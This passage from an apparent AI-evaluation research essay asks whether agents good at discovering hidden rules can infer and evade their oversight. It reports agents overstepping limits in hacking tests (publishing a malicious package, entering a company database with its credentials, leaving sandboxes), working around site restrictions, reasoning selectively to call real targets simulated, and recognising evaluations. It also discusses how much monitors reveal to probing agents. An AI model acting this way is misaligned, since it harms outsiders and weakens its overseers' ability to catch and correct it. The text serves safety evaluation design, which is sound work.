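Their disagreement matters most when the user hasn't asked for the action. In one example, the user asks the agent to look for calendar conflicts, and the proposed action is to move a meeting. Across 12 pairs of this type, removing the request reduced how often each model acted by 78 to 100 percentage points, while the share of student votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. If the examiner treats the majority label as correct, models that stop to ask lose marks for a choice that nearly half the votes supported. It would be better to report clear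 and disputed cases separately, and to accept a question as a good response in the disputed ones.

A constraint can be clear even when it is unclear who has authority over it. With instructions stating that the server's owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o continued past the notice in four of five runs, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still withdrew. Either response is defensible unless the examiner has specified who can lift the constraint.

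Writing the rule down removes much of this difficulty. When a written policy determined the answer, the three models that Pochampally tested chose correctly 97% to 100% of the time. But in *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under many stated constraints, every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the tasks. Models commonly had trouble with limits on the number of tool calls. Applying a rule to one decision is probably easier than keeping count of tool calls over a long task, so an evaluation should test both.

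### Harmless checks

An agent that doesn't know whether an action is allowed has to find out somehow. Suppose a test has 50 tasks in which an action is allowed and 50 in which it is forbidden, and the user's request is the same in both. Only a permissions record shows which is which. Here is how three simple agents would score:

| Agent | Tasks handled correctly | Forbidden actions | "Violations" if every check counts as one |
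|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the record, then decides | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Always acts | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always refuses | 50 | 0 | 0 |

If a score penalizes every probe, the best agent gets the lowest score and the agent that refuses everything gets the highest. Training on such a score would teach agents to guess or refuse instead of checking. Penalizing questions to the user would have the same effect, because asking is also a way to learn the rules.

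*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, avoids this by pairing an authorised version of each task with an unauthorised one. An agent passes a pair only if it does the work in the first and causes no harm in the second. It has to look up records to find out whether a task is authorised, and the safe approach is to check this before opening anything protected. An agent that opens a protected record and then refuses the request has already exceeded its authority, even if its final decision is right.

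A useful criterion for a probe is whether it would still be acceptable if the agent turned out not to have permission. Reading a policy or asking the owner meets this criterion, but opening a private file just to check its permissions does not. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the user asked for a sales target from the agent's workspace, and Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file. The task involved looking for information, but that file was off limits regardless of what the agent hoped to learn.

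Agents seem to overstep less often when they consult the user. Zhang and colleagues kept a simulated user available throughout, and agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after controlling for the model, harness and type of task. This doesn't prove that asking prevents violations, because agents may ask more often when they are already being careful. Making the user unreachable in a random half of the runs could settle the question.

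An agent that asks too many questions is useless, so the examiner should count how often it asks when it already has clear permission. The examiner can also grant permission when the agent asks and see what it does next. Pochampally did this in 120 cases where the agent had asked only for permission, and the agent went ahead in 117 of them.

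## Whether skill at finding rules carries over to oversight

An agent that asks for permission learns about its oversight from the people who run it. One that is good at finding hidden rules might also infer a good deal about its oversight, including things nobody meant it to know. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Each of these responds to only some of the model's behaviour.

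### Why the skill might carry over

Suppose an office system recomputes an order's total when its quantity changes, and sends every refund above 500 to a manager. Most people would call only the refund rule a form of oversight. But an agent that edits records and watches what happens could discover either rule with a few well-chosen edits, because both link an action to a response.

The general argument is that if a monitor is a function from actions to responses, an agent that can infer hidden functions from a few probes can infer this one too. It can then predict which of its actions people will see, and it will act on that prediction. This isn't necessarily bad, since an agent that knows which refunds go to the manager can attach the receipts in advance. The worry is that an agent could use the same knowledge to avoid review.

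In October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If limited ability keeps the risk low, an ability that helps agents understand their overseers deserves attention. METR was judging capability in general, though, so its review doesn't show that rule discovery is the ability that matters.

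### What a monitor lets an agent learn

A probe has an expected information gain of zero if the agent sees the same result whatever the monitor does. Three of Anthropic's own systems differ greatly in this respect:

| Monitor | What the agent sees when the monitor objects |
|---|---|
| Auto mode in Claude Code | The action fails, with a reason, and the agent carries on |
| Real-time classifier in high-risk evaluations | The action fails and the task ends, while a person gets an alert |
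| Offline monitoring | Nothing, because the review happens later |

Only auto mode answers each attempt with a yes or no, as Wason did, but three refusals in a row trigger a prompt to the user. An agent facing the real-time classifier described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gets at most one refusal per run. If the harness clears the agent's memory, the agent starts the next run knowing nothing. Even an agent that sees its refusals may learn little from them, because each may rule out almost nothing, as a wrong guess at a combination lock rules out only one combination.

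Probing also risks attracting attention, which Wason's students never had to worry about. If each probe has a 10% chance of being noticed, an agent has only a 35% chance of making ten unnoticed. The UK government's AI Security Institute saw this happen in a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to reach the institute's evaluation systems that it set off a security alert. People who notice such probing can stop the agent or change the rule it was learning.

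These points weaken the argument for carry-over but don't refute it, because an agent can learn about oversight in other ways. If a developer rewards a model during training for work that a monitor did not flag, the model may learn over thousands of episodes what it could never learn in one. Anthropic says it modified its classifier for training environments to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. An agent can also make inferences about oversight from clues that the monitor didn't supply.

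### Evaluation awareness

The clearest example of such inference is *evaluation awareness*, in which an agent infers that it is being tested. Examiners usually try to hide the test, and nothing in the environment confirms a correct guess. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests a model's conduct rather than its ability.

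That figure counts how often the model raised the possibility of a test, which isn't the same as discovering that it was in one. Suppose half of a model's sessions are tests, and it suspects a test in 96% of those. If it also suspects one in 10% of its real sessions, its suspicion provides 0.64 of a possible 1 bit of information about whether a session is a test. If it suspects one in 80% of its real sessions, that falls to 0.05 bits. To treat evaluation awareness as a discovery, an examiner therefore needs to know how often the model suspects a test in real sessions.

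It also matters which fact the agent has inferred. It may infer that it is in a test, that its surroundings are simulated, or that the examiners are studying its conduct, and any of these can be true without the others. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested for these inferences separately. The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded whether a model attacked people who had nothing to do with the exercise. The earlier model Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation unprompted in only 2% of runs, but it mentioned alignment 45% of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for.

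GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its tool calls were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in less than 10%. This is mixed evidence for carry-over. Astra is also among the best models at unfamiliar games, but Claude Opus 5, which beat Astra on the first levels of WITNESS, was among the models below 10%. Recognising fabricated results may also require little of what rule-discovery tests measure, because an agent can recognise a test from a message that reads as if a language model wrote it, without choosing any probes.

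Models' awareness of being tested complicates every later measurement of their conduct. Newer Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5 in the 100 exercises, but also recognised the exercises as alignment tests more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from awareness. cheema (2026) raises a similar problem with Anthropic's own audits in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Using tools that read a model's internal state, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't know how far to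 discount the good results.

### Would better hypothesis testing have prevented the 2026 incidents?

In the summer of 2026, several AI agents harmed or tried to harm outsiders during tests of their hacking skill. Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to retrieve a secret from a practice network. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

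In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. All 15 probably belonged to security companies that examine new packages, but the model then used one company's credentials to enter its live database. Throughout, the model wrote that the internet around it was simulated.

Anthropic calls the problem *biased reasoning*, meaning that a model reads evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. To measure it, the company showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. In 72% of its actions it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in the other 27% it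 didn't address whether the evidence was real.

The model thus had enough evidence and could interpret it in another setting. In the terms of Menaged and colleagues, it failed at reasoning rather than at collecting evidence. Mythos 5 also never systematically tested whether the internet was real, but the second incident suggests that testing alone would not have been enough.

That incident involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. It stopped to investigate whether its internet was real, running experiments and writing about 50,000 tokens on the question. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of its evidence pointed to a real system, while the model had interpreted only 31% that way. It reached the same wrong conclusion in 75% of replays of this stretch.

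An agent can't test whether it is on the real internet or a perfect replica, because both would give the same results. Every probe has an expected information gain of zero, like a triple that fits all the candidate rules in Wason's game. The agent therefore has to consider what happens if it is wrong, and even a small chance that the systems belong to real people is a good reason to stop.

When asked, Mythos 5 sometimes admitted a small chance of real harm, such as 10%. When Anthropic then asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7% of cases.

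### When clearer evidence did not change the action

Replays of the Mythos 5 session suggest that misreading the evidence was not the only reason the model acted badly. Anthropic replayed the session from two points after adding signs that the internet was real. At the later point, just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went on to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, stayed at around 45%.

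Telling the model plainly that one connection led to the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. In 22% of those replays, though, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a wider gap between words and actions in a different incident. In July, UK AISI had given Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. The model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real person. The researchers made up to 16 edits to the summary from which the model resumed its work, each adding information that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said,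 when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every replay with 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays, so the true rate is plausibly between 4% and 30%.

An explicit warning seems to have worked better in Anthropic's replays than in these. But the warnings were in different places and the two incidents involved different actions, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it.

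Better hypothesis testing would thus have done little for Mythos 5 unless its conduct had also depended on the answer. The picture is different for the other two models that Anthropic studied closely:

| Model | What it got wrong | Did it test the idea? | Effect of correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Whether the internet was real | No | Signs of reality changed its statements, not its actions |
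| Internal research model | Whether the internet was real | Yes, but it misread the results | It stopped in every replay in which its reasoning began by saying the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whether it had permission | Almost never | Action against the target fell from 69% to 23%, or to 0% |

Opus 4.7 identified the website as a real company's but treated the company as a participant in the exercise, because the site was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. Extra evidence that the company was real made no difference, as one would expect. A banner on the company's system denying permission cut the model's actions to 23%, most of them only reading, and a note from the operator stopped them. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model always acknowledged that nobody had. If it had checked for permission during the session, it might well have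 avoided the attack.

The distinction between rules of the world and constraints helps explain what went wrong here. "You do not have internet access" describes the world, and in these sessions it was false. A model that discovered this still hadn't been told what it was allowed to do. Anthropic now advises evaluators to write such boundaries as instructions.

### Ability and inclination

Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave clearly invalid reasons more often than less capable Anthropic models did. We would expect the opposite if biased reasoning came from weak reasoning in general, in which case training in rule discovery might help. In one case, Mythos 5 noticed that a software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool and inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI. A person who uses such a tool would have the same file, so the file isn't evidence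 either way. All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, and that conclusion let the model continue.

Ordinary rule-discovery tests can't detect this bias. A student in Wason's experiment gained nothing if the rule was "rising numbers" instead of "adding two", whereas Mythos 5 could finish its task only if one of the hypotheses was true. An agent could therefore do very well on ARC-AGI-3 and still misread evidence that it should stop.

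Training can change behavior substantially. Anthropic took a checkpoint from partway through Mythos 5's training and trained a copy with more *alignment environments*, such as tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible and that reward only accepting failure. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the copy 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Mythos 5.1, a later and more capable model, averaged 1.6. A model grader assigned all of these scores, using twelve scenarios chosen because they elicited the bias, so the differences are more meaningful than the exact values.

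Models can also respond differently to the same feedback from a monitor. Anthropic estimated that auto mode would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions in its incident and 55% of Opus 4.7's during its attack. In a small number of replays with the refusals included, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was refused again, while Opus 4.7 generally left the real target alone. Mythos 5 made only simple changes between attempts, which looks more like persistence than an accurate idea of what the monitor would accept.

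Oversight can fail even when an agent has discovered nothing about it. A monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning mistakenly described the targets as simulated and the monitor accepted that description. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to evade oversight, and skill at finding rules played no visible part in the failure.

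Incidents also occurred outside hacking exercises. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) covers Anthropic's October report that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. Anthropic said that in most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It called the impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. To work around a restriction, a model has to notice that an action is blocked, but it doesn't have to recognise that the action is prohibited.

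Conduct has improved since then, at least in tests. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic figures that Help Net Security reported in November 2026. A fall that large makes it hard to believe that more capable agents inevitably break more constraints. But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, so its 3.1% may understate how often it would do this when unwatched. The trend also isn't steady. In earlier tests, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to continue it.

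UK AISI's December research shows why a model's ability to evade a monitor and its inclination to try should be measured separately. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that people can catch it doing something undesirable, and reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening. In one experiment, the researchers asked models to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions. According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs in the weakest sandbox, but when it did try, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

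Those two figures imply that Mythos 5.2 got out unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs. An earlier model that never refused and succeeded 15% of the time would have had almost the same total. The totals alone would hide both the increase in ability and the frequent refusals. The experiment also doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 had discovered how the monitor worked. It may have just been better at the task, and the monitor caught nearly every attempt that needed the most complicated actions.

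### Comparing models

Neither Anthropic nor UK AISI related these models' conduct to their scores on rule-discovery tests. A rough comparison is possible for five of the models in the 100 simulated exercises:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | WITNESS, first five levels | Runs with an attempted attack on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 27.6 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 1% |
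| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 23.0 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 22.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | – | 0% |

Better rule-finders attacked more often among the four models with an ARC-AGI-3 score (rank correlation 0.8), but less often among the four with a WITNESS score (−0.4). Four models are far too few for either correlation to mean much. The attack rates are also hard to interpret, because Astra usually said its surroundings were fabricated and Opus 4.8 often filled its context window before it could finish an attack.

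Greater skill can also raise a model's attack rate without making the model more willing to attack. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not attack, their stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, while the other models' reasons were mostly that an attack was harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's 0% attack rate is therefore weak evidence of restraint. A better comparison would use constraints that every model could easily break, so differences in behavior would not depend on skill.

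It would also have to hold general ability constant. Let D be a model's skill at discovery, C its rate of violations and G its general ability, and let r be the correlation between any two of them. The correlation between discovery and violations with general ability held constant is

$$r_{DC\cdot G} = \frac{r_{DC} - r_{DG}\,r_{CG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{DG}^2)(1-r_{CG}^2)}}$$

Suppose discovery and violations have a correlation of 0.5, which looks like good evidence for a link. If general ability has a correlation of 0.8 with discovery and 0.6 with violations, the correlation between discovery and violations falls to about 0.04 after controlling for general ability. Nearly all of the apparent link would come from general ability.

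This method needs about 30 models to reliably detect a true correlation of 0.5. Models from one company share much of their data and training, so 30 models from four companies would provide fewer than 30 independent data points. The examiner should set D to the amount a model's score drops when it isn't given the rules.

### Testing the steps separately

Finding where the carry-over argument fails would take more than a study of violations. An examiner could build a harmless simulated office with pairs of rules that are equally hard to find. In each pair, one rule would govern the records and the other would determine which actions need sign-off. If an agent finds both kinds equally often when it can see the office's responses, that supports the claim that the two kinds are alike. Hiding the responses for the sign-off rules would then show how much the agent learns without feedback. The examiner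 would also tell every agent all the rules and measure what it does, so that an agent that is bad at finding rules isn't mistaken for a well-behaved one.

The same office could also test for biased reasoning. In half of the tasks, the evidence would show that the agent may continue, and in the other half, equally strong evidence would show that it must stop. An agent that reads evidence poorly but is not biased will make about as many mistakes in each direction. An agent that wrongly concludes "allowed" in 30% of the forbidden tasks but "forbidden" in only 5% of the allowed ones has the problem Anthropic found in Mythos 5. Fresh copies of the agent that see the evidence without the task would provide the baseline, as in Anthropic's assessment.

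### Measuring conduct before and after training

The most direct test would train a model to find rules and measure its conduct before and after. Ning and colleagues have shown with WITNESS that training on rule puzzles can raise scores on other benchmarks, but they did not set out to measure conduct. Anthropic has compared conduct before and after a different kind of training. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating, then ran it through simulated hacking incidents. In one scenario, the trained model attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did so. Anthropic also tested the model from before the extra training and saw nothing as severe. This kind of comparison can evidently detect a large change in conduct.

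For rule puzzles, the study would also need the control that the WITNESS training lacked, a copy that trains with the rules provided. Here is an invented result:

| Copy of the model | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on puzzles with hidden rules | 10% | 16% |
| Trained on the same puzzles with the rules given | 10% | 15% |
| No further training | 10% | 10% |

Judging by the second row, five of the six extra points appear to come from training on these puzzles at all, rather than from learning to discover rules, perhaps because the training made the model pursue winning more persistently. Without that row, a reader would conclude that learning to discover rules had made the model worse. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680 separate scenarios for each copy, and telling 15% from 16% would take about 20,000. A realistic study could therefore rule out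 a large effect of discovery but not a small one.

The researchers should check the puzzles carefully for shortcuts. If a model can win some of them by exploiting a fault, the training will also reward cheating, and Anthropic's experiment shows that this alone can make a model behave much worse. They should also train several models of each kind, because two training runs can differ by chance. Anthropic faced this problem when it compared two versions of Mythos 5, one trained with early alignment environments and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic released that version and now thinks leaving the environments out was a mistake.

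Practice at inferring hidden facts might also make a model better at recognising tests. It could then break fewer rules in the evaluation but just as many, or more, in ordinary work. The researchers should therefore measure evaluation awareness in every copy before and after training, and include reviewed records of real work where a violation would do little damage. If the trained copy behaves better only where it suspects a test, the training has taught it something about its overseers but has not made it more willing to follow their rules.
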